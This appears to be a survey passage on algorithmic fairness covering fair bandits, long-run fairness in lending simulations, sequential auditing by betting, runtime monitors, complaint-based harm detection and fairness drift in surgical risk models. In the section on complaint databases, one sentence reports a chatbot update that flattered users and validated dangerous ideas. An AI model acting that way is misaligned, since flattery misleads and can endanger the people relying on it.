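Joseph and colleagues' requirement covers the applicants who actually appear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, extend it to every case that could appear. They have in mind platforms that decide which seller or video creator to show each visitor. A platform might treat a seller fairly when the shopper is typical but unfairly when the shopper is unusual, and a check of recent decisions could easily miss this.

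If rewards are a weighted sum of features, this stronger requirement raises the lowest achievable regret from order $\log T$ to order $(\log T)^2$. Ignoring constants, that is about a ninefold increase over 10,000 rounds. The result assumes that each seller is clearly the best choice for some share of shoppers, which guarantees a steady supply of useful data about every seller. It therefore doesn't cover cases where one seller is always slightly behind.

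Fake reviews can make the requirement harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose two sellers are equally good, and a rival posts bad reviews of one of them early on. The platform rates that seller lower and stops showing it, so the seller gets no honest reviews to correct the mistake. Shoppers are just as happy with the other seller, so the platform's regret is zero, as it was for the language models in the hiring game.

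Zhang and Wang prove that an attacker who distorts rewards can cause a number of unfair decisions that grows in proportion to $T$, using total distortion that grows only like a power of $\log T$. Their remedy is to explore longer and require larger differences before favoring anyone. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, where the attacker distorted the rewards of five of ten options, the modified algorithm made far fewer unfair decisions than the ordinary fair algorithm. But the developer has to know the total distortion in advance, which few platforms could estimate more than roughly, and the extra regret is proportional to it.

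### Minimum shares, proportional shares and ranks within groups

Once the employer knows the agencies' success rates, meritocratic fairness lets it give every job to the best one, however small the difference. Other researchers want the remaining options to keep some share. Patil and colleagues guarantee each option a minimum rate of selection, and Wang and colleagues tie each option's exposure to its merit. If the true success rates are 70% for Ames, 60% for Birch and 20% for Cole, simple versions of these rules give the following results:

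| Rule | Ames | Birch | Cole | Hires who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best agency | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| At least 20% each | 60% | 20% | 20% | 58% |
| In proportion to success rate | 47% | 40% | 13% | 59% |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

The minimum and proportional shares lower the employer's success rate permanently, while meritocratic fairness lowers it only during learning. However, the shares also keep giving the employer data on every agency, so it will notice if Cole improves. Guaranteed shares seem reasonable for sellers who want to appear in search results, but they are a poor fit for loans because lending to people who are likely to default would damage the borrowers' credit.

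Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, question whether an agent should compare rewards across groups at all. A group may have lower rewards because its members could not afford the same training. Rewards can also be impossible to compare, as with citation counts in different academic fields. They therefore compare each candidate with others from the same group. A candidate's relative rank is

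$$F_g(r) = P(\text{reward} \le r \mid G=g)$$

where $r$ is the candidate's expected reward. Suppose a candidate from group A has an expected score of 80, which is better than 70% of group A, and a candidate from group B has 72, which is better than 90% of group B. The agent picks the candidate from group B.

This rule produces demographic parity without imposing it as a constraint. The ranks within each group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the group's distribution of scores, so if each round has one candidate from each group, every candidate is equally likely to have the top rank. The agent also keeps selecting from every group, so it needs no separate exploration. Grazzi and colleagues use half of the past rounds to estimate how features predict reward and the other half to estimate each group's distribution.

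The rank-based method was tested on US census data, with income as the reward, ten candidates per round and six ethnic groups. It selected about the same percentage of candidates from each group, while two standard algorithms selected noticeably smaller percentages from four of the six. It earned more reward than random selection but less than an algorithm that always chose the candidate with the highest predicted income.

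Ranking people within their own group corrects some kinds of unfair data but not others. If managers rate every woman 10 points too low, the ranking among women is still right, so using ranks removes the bias. But if they mark down only mothers, mothers still rank too low among women. In lending, a group's top-ranked applicant may still be someone a loan would hurt.

### Long-term reward

All of these rules assume that today's selections don't change tomorrow's applicants. In a Markov decision process they do, and judging options by immediate reward would forbid useful investments. Jabbari and colleagues give the example of a firm that recruits more widely. Its new hires may be less productive at first, but the firm ends up with a stronger pool of applicants. They therefore compare actions by long-term reward:

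$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) \ge \pi(a' \mid s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

Exact fairness of this kind can make learning impractically slow. Suppose there are 20 states in a row, and in each state one action moves the agent a step forward while the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 per round except perhaps the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the agent has seen the last state, it has no evidence about whether moving forward is better, so fairness requires it to choose between the two actions with equal probability. It then needs 19 steps forward in a row, which takes just over a million rounds on average. An algorithm without the fairness constraint can reach the last state in 19 rounds. With 30 states the average exceeds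 a billion rounds, and with $k$ actions per state and $n$ states the time grows like $k^n$.

Allowing slightly unequal probabilities barely helps. If the agent may choose one action 55% of the time and the other 45%, it still needs about 190,000 rounds to cross the 20 states. Ignoring small differences in quality helps much more. This weaker requirement forbids favoring an action only when it is worse by more than some tolerance. Discounting makes distant rewards small, so the agent has to be careful only about consequences within a limited number of steps. Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm for this requirement runs in time polynomial in the number of states.

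The time is still exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and this is provably unavoidable. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 10 to 100, so the time bound is longest for agents that look furthest ahead. The result is a worst case, and a real hiring process may be nothing like a row of 20 states. But it rules out a general guarantee that an agent can treat people exactly fairly at every step and still learn long-run effects quickly.

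### Equalizing long-run results between groups

Most later work gives up fairness in every decision and limits the difference between groups over the whole period. A typical objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_A(\pi)-V_B(\pi)| \le \varepsilon$$

$$V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t b_t \;\middle|\; G=g\right]$$

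where $r_t$ is the lender's reward in round $t$, $b_t$ is what the decision gives a member of the group, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated gap. If $b_t$ is the change in a borrower's credit score, the constraint equalizes the groups' long-run returns. A developer can instead equalize benefit rates, such as the share of good borrowers who get loans:

$$B_g(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{D_t=1,\,Y_t=1\} \mid G=g\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{Y_t=1\} \mid G=g\right]}$$

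Without discounting, this is the calculation that gave 77% and 63% for the lender whose approval rates were equal in each of two years.

Developers often replace the fairness constraint with a penalty. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) maximize profit minus $\beta C^2$, where $C$ is the gap between the groups' average gains in qualification. Their objective also includes a term that keeps each policy update small. The choice of $\beta$ can determine which policy is selected. Suppose one policy earns 100 with a gap of 10 and another earns 92 with a gap of 2. At $\beta = 0.1$ they score 90 and 91.6, so the fairer policy is selected. At $\beta = 0.05$ they score 95 and 91.8, so the less fair one is. A regulator can easily set a maximum gap, but it would be hard to say in advance which $\beta$ achieves it.

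Equal gains also leave the original gap in place. If group A starts with an average score of 650 and group B with 600, both can gain 40 points and remain 50 apart. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that counts the initial difference.

### Policies that are fair only in the end

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, take a different approach and choose the final state first. They look for a single fixed policy under which the groups' credit scores settle into a stable, fair distribution. If $P_g^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between scores under policy $\pi$, the stable distribution $\mu_g$ for group $g$ satisfies

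$$\mu_g = \mu_g P_g^{\pi}$$

In this final state, the policy maximizes profit while keeping the equal-opportunity gap below a limit. Further conditions ensure that scores reach the same final distribution regardless of their starting distribution.

The method is easier to follow with only two scores, low and high. Suppose that each year 30% of low scorers move up and 20% of high scorers move down. The share of high scorers then settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. If group A starts at 80% and group B at 20%, the gap of 60 points halves every year and is down to 7.5 points after three years. Suppose another policy moves only 3% up and 2% down each year. The share again settles at 60% in both groups, so this policy also meets a requirement that covers only the final state, even though the gap takes nearly 14 years to halve.

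Rateike and colleagues tested their method on the 2003 credit scores, divided into four levels, with assumed rules for how scores change. From ten different starting distributions, scores converged to the same final distribution within 200 simulated steps. They also simulated lenders that retrained a model at every step. The retrained model that had to be fair at each step met that requirement by approving everyone. The fixed long-term policy became about as fair as that model and earned only slightly less than a lender with no fairness requirement.

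Another experiment compared two lending policies. One maximized profit subject to long-run equal opportunity. The other maximized the share of people able to repay, as a nonprofit lender might, as long as it didn't lose money in the long run. For about the first 40 steps, the nonprofit policy had the smaller equal-opportunity gap. After that it became highly unfair, and the policy designed for equal opportunity did better. An auditor who compared the two at step 20 would have recommended the policy that was less fair in the long run. It is unclear how long 40 steps would take in practice. They would take a little over three years at one step per month, and 40 years at one step per year.

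Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that the period before convergence may be unfair and could damage public trust. A fair final state does little to help people who need a loan before then and who may not live to see it.

### Whether short-run and long-run fairness conflict

Lear and Zhang examine the conflict by splitting a long-run gap into three parts. Suppose group A's average score rises by 35 points more than group B's. Fifteen of those points are the spurious effect, which would have arisen even if the lender had refused everyone, perhaps because group A's wages rose faster. Another 15 might come directly from the loans, because members of A received more of them or gained more from each. The remaining 5 are the delayed effect of earlier loans, which moved people to scores from which they gained more even without another loan.

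Benefit fairness is a short-run standard under which people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If the benefit people would get from a loan is distributed the same way in both groups, benefit fairness brings the direct effect to zero and agrees with the aim of long-run equality.

Benefit fairness and equal average gains can conflict when the share of people who would benefit greatly differs between groups. Suppose 60% of group A would gain 50 points from a loan and the rest would gain 10, while in group B only 30% would gain 50 and the rest 10. A lender that approves everyone with the large benefit and half of those with the small one in both groups satisfies benefit fairness, but the average gain is 32 points in A and 18.5 in B. Even if the lender approved everyone in B, the average there would be only 22, so to equalize the gains it would have to refuse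 some people in A who would gain 50.

Lear and Zhang trained their policies in three versions of D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulator. Their long-run penalty reduced the gap in gains more than three other methods did, and profits stayed competitive. An extra penalty for violating benefit fairness tended to lower profit. Training reduced the direct effect more easily than the delayed one. This is discouraging because delayed effects are most likely to be missed by a check of current decisions.

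Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure the conflict in lost profit. They require the groups' average scores to differ by no more than a limit $\alpha$ after the lender's decisions. The price of fairness is the largest share of profit that this can cost:

$$\text{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{profit of the best fair policy in } I}{\text{profit of the best policy in } I}\right)$$

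where $I$ ranges over all possible populations and payoffs. For a single round, they prove that the price can be close to 1 even when the groups are almost identical.

Suppose 1% of group A has a score of 600 and is certain to repay. Everyone else in both groups has a score of 500, and a loan to them would lose money and lower their scores. The group averages are 501 and 500. If each repaid loan adds 75 points, lending to the 1% raises A's average by 0.75 and widens the gap to 1.75 points. With a limit of 1 point, the lender can't make any of its profitable loans and loses 100% of its profit. With a limit of 1.1 points, it can make about 13% of them. The only other way to meet the limit is to lower group A's average by making bad loans there, which the theorem excludes.

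Jabbari and Wang find that fairness can cost a lender almost nothing over many rounds if it lends to everyone whose score a loan would raise on average, including people on whom it loses money at first. Their scores climb to the maximum, the lender earns more from them, and the gap closes. In a simulation of a million people over 100 steps, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximized profit in every round.

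The gap closes largely because credit scores have a maximum, so the leading group eventually stops gaining and the other catches up. In Eutopia, wealth has no upper limit, and lending to everyone made the gap far larger. The result may therefore not extend to income and savings, which have no maximum and are what borrowers ultimately care about.

One of the two theorems behind the long-run result also needs an extreme assumption, that anyone the lender might invest in fails with probability at most $\beta/(N x_{\max})$. Here $\beta$ measures group A's initial advantage, $x_{\max}$ is the top score and $N$ is a large constant. On a 100-point scale with an advantage of 5 points, even $N = 10$ allows a failure rate of only 0.5%. A lender that needs 80% of borrowers to repay would already make a profit on all of these people, so it would have nobody left to invest in. The other theorem assumes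 each person borrows many times before their score changes, so luck averages out. The simulation is more encouraging than either theorem because the policy still worked when success rose only gradually with the score.

These results suggest that the conflict exists when groups start out different and fades if their circumstances converge. A patient lender may recover its early losses, but borrowers who default in the early rounds are also harmed, and the price of fairness doesn't include that harm.

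### Unjust rewards and unknown dynamics

Joseph and colleagues define a person's merit as the expected reward to the agent, while Jabbari and colleagues use the long-term reward. If past injustice has lowered the reward from choosing a group's members, an agent can satisfy either requirement and still pass the injustice on. For instance, the exploring hiring algorithm learned from the decisions of the company's managers, so meritocratic fairness would have required it to respect their preferences. Long-run constraints on borrowers' gains avoid part of this problem because the lender's profit is no longer the only measure. But someone still has to decide which gains to count, and a credit score can miss improvements in work, income and food, as in the South African loan experiment.

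Developers rarely know how people respond to decisions. Reinforcement learning can discover this by trial and error, but it needs many trials. An advertising platform may have enough, but a lender waits months to learn whether each borrower repays. Meta, for example, uses reinforcement learning to adjust who sees its housing ads. Rateike and colleagues prefer to estimate the dynamics from existing data and then calculate the policy. They concede that few suitable datasets follow people over time, and that experts who fill the gaps with assumptions may confirm their own beliefs.

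A modest error in the assumed rates of change can undo the guarantee. In the example with two scores, suppose the developer believes that 30% of low scorers in both groups move up each year, but in group B only 20% do. Group B then settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 50% high scorers instead of 60%. The policy still converges, as guaranteed, but to a permanent gap of 10 percentage points between the groups. If B started at 20% high scorers, it would reach only 39% after two years, when the developer had predicted 50%. Comparing the prediction with the actual scores would therefore reveal the mistake long before the system settled.

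## Statistical monitoring of deployed systems

A developer who compares predictions with results every month needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, because the two will differ a little by chance alone. The tests used in an ordinary audit don't provide one, because they assume that the auditor looks at the data only once.

### Why repeating an ordinary audit fails

If a lender treats two groups equally, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of reporting a gap. If an auditor tests the lender after every 200 decisions, up to 1,000, using all the data so far each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten equally spaced tests it is about 19%, and if the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

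The auditor could compensate for repeated testing by using stricter significance levels, such as 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried repeated tests with and without this correction on data about credit defaults and US incomes. The uncorrected tests occasionally found a real gap sooner than any other method, but only at settings where they also raised false alarms more than half the time. The stricter levels mostly prevented false alarms but made the auditor slow to notice real gaps. Chugg and colleagues instead recommend a sequential test, which stays valid however often the auditor checks the results.

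### Testing by betting

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. Before seeing each pair, she stakes a share $\lambda$ of her wealth on the lender approving the applicant from group A and refusing the one from group B. Her wealth then becomes

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left[\,1 + \lambda_t\,(D_t^A - D_t^B)\right]$$

where $D$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With $\lambda = 0.2$, her wealth rises by 20% if the lender approves only the applicant from A, falls by 20% if it approves only the one from B, and otherwise stays the same. A negative $\lambda$ is a bet that the lender favors group B.

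If the approval rates are equal, a win and a loss are equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 to at most one in 20, even if she checks it after every pair and never stops. If it reaches 20, she can reject equality at the 5% level.

Suppose the lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. The auditor wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of her bets, loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and breaks even on the rest. The best constant bet is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the logarithm of her wealth then grows on average by

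$$0.3\ln 1.2 + 0.2\ln 0.8 \approx 0.0101$$

per pair. She needs ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 300 pairs.

| Approval rates, A and B | Best bet | Average number of pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.38 | 76 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.20 | 300 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.07 | 2,700 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The last row has the approval rates of the lender that passed the four-fifths test with 100 applicants per group. The number of pairs also varies widely by chance, with a standard deviation of about 240 for approval rates of 60% and 50%.

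The auditor doesn't know the best bet in advance, and if she bets too much, her wealth can shrink over time even when the gap is real. This happens with a bet of 0.4 at 60% and 50%. Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after each pair, never betting more than half of the current wealth.

If a regulator wants to ignore small differences, the auditor plays two games, one for each direction of the difference. She subtracts the tolerated gap from her winnings in each and raises the alarm if her wealth in either game reaches 40. With approval rates of 60% and 50% and a tolerance of 5 points, she needs about 1,450 pairs to raise the alarm.

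The test also works if the lender's model or its applicants change, so it can detect a gap that appears long after the first audit. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the test detected the change and kept its false alarms within the chosen limit. But the auditor may lose money while the model is fair. With a constant bet of 0.2, 300 pairs at equal approval rates of 50% would typically reduce her wealth to about 0.05. If a gap of 60% to 50% then opened, she would need about 600 pairs to detect it instead of 300. The adjustable bet reduces this loss because it stays near zero while there is no gap. A lender that favors group A one month and group B the next could still avoid detection indefinitely, so low wealth is not evidence that a lender is fair.

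### Monitors that estimate the current gap

Other monitors estimate the size of the gap as each decision comes in. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes one for lending. The monitor reads each applicant's group and credit score, the bank's decision, and whether an approved borrower repaid. After each applicant, it outputs an interval for the current difference between the two groups' average credit scores.

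The monitor doesn't need to know the bank's policy or how likely people are to repay. It does need a rule, called the change function, for how each event affects a group's average score. In their example, a repayment raises a borrower's score by one point, a default lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it alone. In a group of $N$ people, each repayment therefore raises the average by $1/N$. If $x_s$ is the score of the group's $s$-th applicant and $C_s$ is the total change in the group's average after that applicant, the estimate is

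$$\hat{\mu}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(x_s - C_{s-1}\right) + C_{t-1}$$

The monitor subtracts from each score the change that had already happened when that person applied. This makes old and new scores comparable, so the monitor can average them all and then add the total change back to get the present average.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulator. Its estimates matched the true gap at every step, and each update took about 3 microseconds. The gap again ended up wider under the equal-opportunity bank. A similar monitor also worked in a simulation where an agency divides limited attention among several places and incidents become more frequent in the places it neglects.

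The intervals can be wide. For scores from 0 to 10, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval for the gap of about ±1.9 points after 1,000 applicants from each group, and ±0.19 points after 100,000.

The greater weakness is the change function, because the simulated scores followed the rule that the monitor assumed, so the simulation did not test what happens when that rule is wrong. Suppose a group's average score falls steadily by 20 points, but the rule accounts for only 10 of them, perhaps because borrowers are also defaulting on loans from other banks. The monitor would report a fall of about 15 points, however many applicants it observed. The monitor also assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group and that the bank learns immediately whether they repay. If people with low scores stop applying, the group will appear to be doing better than it is.

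### Which assumptions a monitor needs

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, compare monitors by the assumptions about change that each relies on. They treat decisions about a group as tosses of a coin whose bias can vary. A monitor can always calculate the approval rate so far, but without assumptions it can't narrow down the long-run rate at all. For example, a lender that has refused everyone until now might keep doing so forever or start approving everyone tomorrow.

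A monitor based on a wrong assumption can give a precise but incorrect estimate. Suppose a lender alternates between long strict periods, when it approves 10% of applicants, and equally long lenient ones, when it approves 90%. A monitor that assumes a constant rate might report a narrow interval around 10%, although the long-run rate is 50%. Avoiding this error requires knowing roughly how quickly the lender's behavior averages out.

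Cano and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of guarantee. The weaker one, which Henzinger and colleagues' interval provides, is a 95% chance of being right at any given moment. With a new interval each day, about 18 a year will be wrong on average, so an auditor who raises an alarm whenever the interval excludes zero repeats the mistake of the five audits. The stronger guarantee is a 95% chance that every interval is right. For a constant approval rate, Cano and colleagues' formulas give a margin of 4.3 percentage points after 1,000 decisions under the weaker guarantee and 9.4 under the stronger one.

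### Auditors with limited access

An outside auditor may be able to send test applications to a model without seeing how it works. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied how many test cases such an auditor needs. Their test ends when the auditor can conclude that the gap between the groups is above 5 percentage points or within that limit, or when the cases run out. Some auditors saw only the model's decisions, while others also saw its scores or its logits, the raw numbers a model computes before converting them into probabilities.

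The models predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, and the auditors had up to 4,000 cases. For one type of model, the average numbers used to check demographic parity between men and women were:

| Data | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, a standard test dataset | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

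Testing logits saved the most cases when the gap was closer to the limit. But the tests on scores and logits compare average values rather than approval rates, so they need their own limits. Some of the saving may come from using an easier limit.

Equal opportunity was much harder to audit. On the Adult data, the same model had a gap of 7.5 points, above the limit. An auditor who saw only decisions reached the right conclusion in 20% of runs and no conclusion in the other 80%. Access to scores or logits didn't solve the problem. An ordinary test using all 3,362 cases was always right, so the sequential test's chance to stop early came with a large loss of accuracy. Its stopping thresholds also come from a simpler problem and don't guarantee a particular error rate, unlike those of the betting test.

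### Monitoring many groups at once

A bank may want to check dozens of branches or combinations of race, sex and age. With ten branches, the auditor can keep a separate wealth for each and raise the alarm only when one reaches 200 instead of 20. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. It works well if one branch is very unfair, but it doesn't combine the evidence when many branches are slightly unfair.

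Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, examine other ways of combining the evidence. If all ten wealths are 1.5, their average is 1.5, but their product is about 58, enough for an alarm. If one branch is at 240 and the other nine are at 0.5, the average is about 24, which raises an alarm, while the product is below 0.5. The paper's balanced test takes the mean of the average and the product, so it does well in both situations.

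In a simulation with 250 data streams, the product and balanced tests typically raised an alarm within 50 steps when three-quarters of the streams had a problem. When only 1% did, the balanced test was nearly as fast as the Bonferroni and average tests, but the product test had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps. The same pattern appeared when the tests were used to check a medical-image model for biased predictions in ten kinds of scan.

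An alarm from the product or balanced test indicates a problem but not which branch is responsible, so the auditor still has to find that branch. The groups also should not overlap. If the auditor multiplies the wealth for women by the wealth for Black women, she counts some decisions twice, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

### Detecting harm from complaints

An auditor without access to the system could ask the people affected. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a database of complaints about a particular system. Their tests compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who used the system. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but 17.5% of complaints, its share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of applicants.

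A group that reports harm at 1.75 times the average rate doesn't necessarily suffer more harm, because some groups complain more readily. The researchers therefore require a limit on how much more readily the group complains. If its ratio of complaints to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, its rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

They tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran a betting test at the 10% level on the reports that the US government received in 2021, in their original order. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. It flagged these groups sooner than the studies that identified young men as the group most at risk, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

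Their second test used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders and simulated complaints from refused applicants. It looked for groups with many refusals among applicants whose debt was low relative to their income. Assuming every refused applicant complained, the betting test needed 1,073 complaints on average to flag a group that complained at least 1.4 times as often as expected for its size. The first group flagged had 1.72 times the average rate of refusals among low-debt applicants. With a threshold of 1.8 instead of 1.4, the test needed nearly 10,000 complaints.

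A high rate of these refusals is weaker evidence of discrimination than it appears, because the rate is a share of all applicants in the group and so depends on what share of them have low debts. If 60% of one group and 30% of another have low debts, and the lender refuses one in ten of these applicants in both groups, the first group's rate is twice as high even though the lender treated both alike.

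Underreporting can also hide harm. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but its members are half as likely to complain, its share of complaints will look normal. This is a serious problem for groups that distrust institutions. People also can't complain about a job advertisement they never saw.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, discuss having such a database run by the developer, an organization that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a government agency or nonprofit. In a June 2026 revision, they write that they know of no such reporting system for AI in mainstream use. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they can't show how often any one system harms a particular group. Social media sometimes fills the gap. In April 2025,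 for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after users began complaining that it flattered them and validated dangerous ideas. But a fault that affects only a small group is much less likely to attract such attention.

### Fairness drift in surgical risk models

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) used the term "fairness drift" for changes in a model's performance that differ between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured it in 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter until 2023. The models followed the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, but the researchers built them for the study, and no hospital used their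 predictions.

At the start, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then fell in both groups, but faster for Black patients, and the gap between the groups grew. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models.

The choice of measure affected the conclusion. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it caught was 18 points lower for women. Over the decade, the accuracy gap widened, while the calibration gap narrowed because the model's risk estimates became less reliable for men. An auditor who tracked only calibration would have reported an improvement in fairness.

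Updating the models didn't reliably help. The researchers recalibrated each model when its predictions deteriorated for patients as a whole, which happened two to six times per model. Recalibration brought the accuracy gap between the sexes almost back to its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and made no difference for pneumonia. It also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men, who accounted for 91% of operations, so the calibration gap ended up larger than without updates.

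Davis and colleagues made many comparisons without fully correcting for their number, so a few of the smaller trends may be due to chance. The study is good evidence that fairness changes after a model's first audit, but it isn't evidence of a feedback loop. The models had no influence on anyone's care, so the drift must have come from something else, such as changes in patients, treatments or record-keeping.

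### Late outcomes, missing outcomes and small groups

Approval rates are available immediately, but a default may take a year or two to occur. If a lender retrains its model every month and counts defaults after 18 months, monitoring defaults only evaluates models that the lender replaced more than a year earlier. By the time the monitoring detects a problem, the lender may have made thousands more loans using the same flawed approach.

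Waiting doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. If an auditor tested equal opportunity by betting on pairs of borrowers who had repaid, her wealth would stay at 1 forever, because the lender would have approved both people in every pair. Pitsiorlas and colleagues could test equal opportunity only because their census data included everyone's true income.

Monitoring approval rates can be a very poor substitute for monitoring equal opportunity. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one model on the Adult data to satisfy demographic parity. Its gap in selection rates was only 0.4 percentage points, but its equal-opportunity gap was 32 points.

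Every method takes longer when a group is small. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a bank needs 15,000 applications to form 300 pairs. Even the veterans' data were too small for some comparisons, so Davis and colleagues compared only Black and white patients. Native American patients, for example, had about 290 operations per quarter, and at the average death rate of 1%, about three would have died.

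Many companies don't know which group each person belongs to and must guess from names or addresses. If the groups are equal in size and 20% of the guesses are wrong in each, rates of 60% and 50% look like 58% and 52%. The auditor then needs about 825 pairs instead of 300. The errors could be more common among the people the lender treats worst, which would hide even more of the gap.

An alarm also doesn't show the cause. The approval gap might have widened because the model was retrained, a local factory closed, or the bank started advertising to different people. Comparing applicants with similar incomes and debts can rule out some explanations, but it can hide harm if earlier refusals caused the differences in income and debt between groups.

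### Equal approvals while scores fall

A monitor can work perfectly and still miss harm if it tracks the wrong quantity. The lender described earlier approved 90% of both groups but lowered group B's average credit score by 2.25 points. In each pair of applicants, the lender has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of approving only the one from A and the same chance of approving only the one from B. The auditor's wealth therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm would be a false alarm about approval rates and would not be evidence of the drop in credit scores.

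Henzinger and colleagues' monitor could detect the fall in scores immediately, given the right change function. But if the developer already knows how much a repayment or a default changes a score, adding up the repayments and defaults gives the same answer.

Without that knowledge, the lender could look up everyone's credit score again a year later and let the auditor bet on how the scores had changed. If she compared the two groups, her wealth would reach 20 after only a few dozen pairs, mostly because group A's average had risen by 57 points. To show that group B's average had fallen, she would need new scores for about 12,000 people in group B, and she still would not know whether the loans had caused the fall.

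## Forecasts and experiments that look for later harm

To find out whether loans caused a group's credit scores to fall, an auditor has to know how the same people would have done under a different policy. The auditor can simulate that policy, estimate its effects from old records, or persuade the lender to run both policies at once and randomly assign each applicant to one of them.

### Simulating many possible futures

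The lending simulators described earlier compare a few policies in one simulated world. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) varies both the policies and the world to find which design choices and uncertainties matter most for long-run fairness.

The developer gives the program a fairness measure, a list of possible designs and an environment model. The model consists of data on the people affected and a rule for how decisions change those people. Where the developer is unsure of a number, the program tries several values. In the lending case, the researchers tried all 768 combinations of two kinds of lender, eight levels of caution about defaults, four score gains for a repayment (8 to 20 points), four score losses for a default (16 to 40 points) and three versions of how scores respond to decisions.

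FairSense simulates each combination repeatedly, because chance makes every run different, and stops when the average is precise to within about 5%. It can score a run by how far unfairness rises above its starting level,

$$\max_t F_t - F_1$$

where $F_t$ is the unfairness at step $t$. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in this score each setting explains, alone or paired with another.

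| Case | Combinations | Average change in unfairness | Most important factor | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Approval gap between white and Black applicants grew by 3.2% | Whether the lender pursues profit alone or equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk | 168 | Gap in risk scores between men and women rose from 0.25% to 2.9% | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | Difference in policing between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crimes discovered outside hot spots | 69% |

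The opioid case simulates software that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of addiction. A patient with a high score may not get enough pain relief and may visit more hospitals, which raises the score further. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, widened the gap more than a neural network did. The cut-off at which doctors acted on the score made little difference, so a developer could concentrate on the model instead.

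The policing case uses Akpinar and colleagues' forecasting model. Unfairness grew less when officers discovered more of the crime outside the predicted hot spots, which suggests sending some patrols there. But officers also discovered fewer crimes overall under the fairer combinations.

How much a factor appears to matter depends on the range of values the developer tries. The researchers varied the discovery rate from 20% to 50% outside hot spots and from 80% to 100% inside them. The wider range makes the outside rate look about twice as important as it would if both ranges were equally wide. But the outside rate explained 15 times as much variation as the inside rate, so it probably does matter more.

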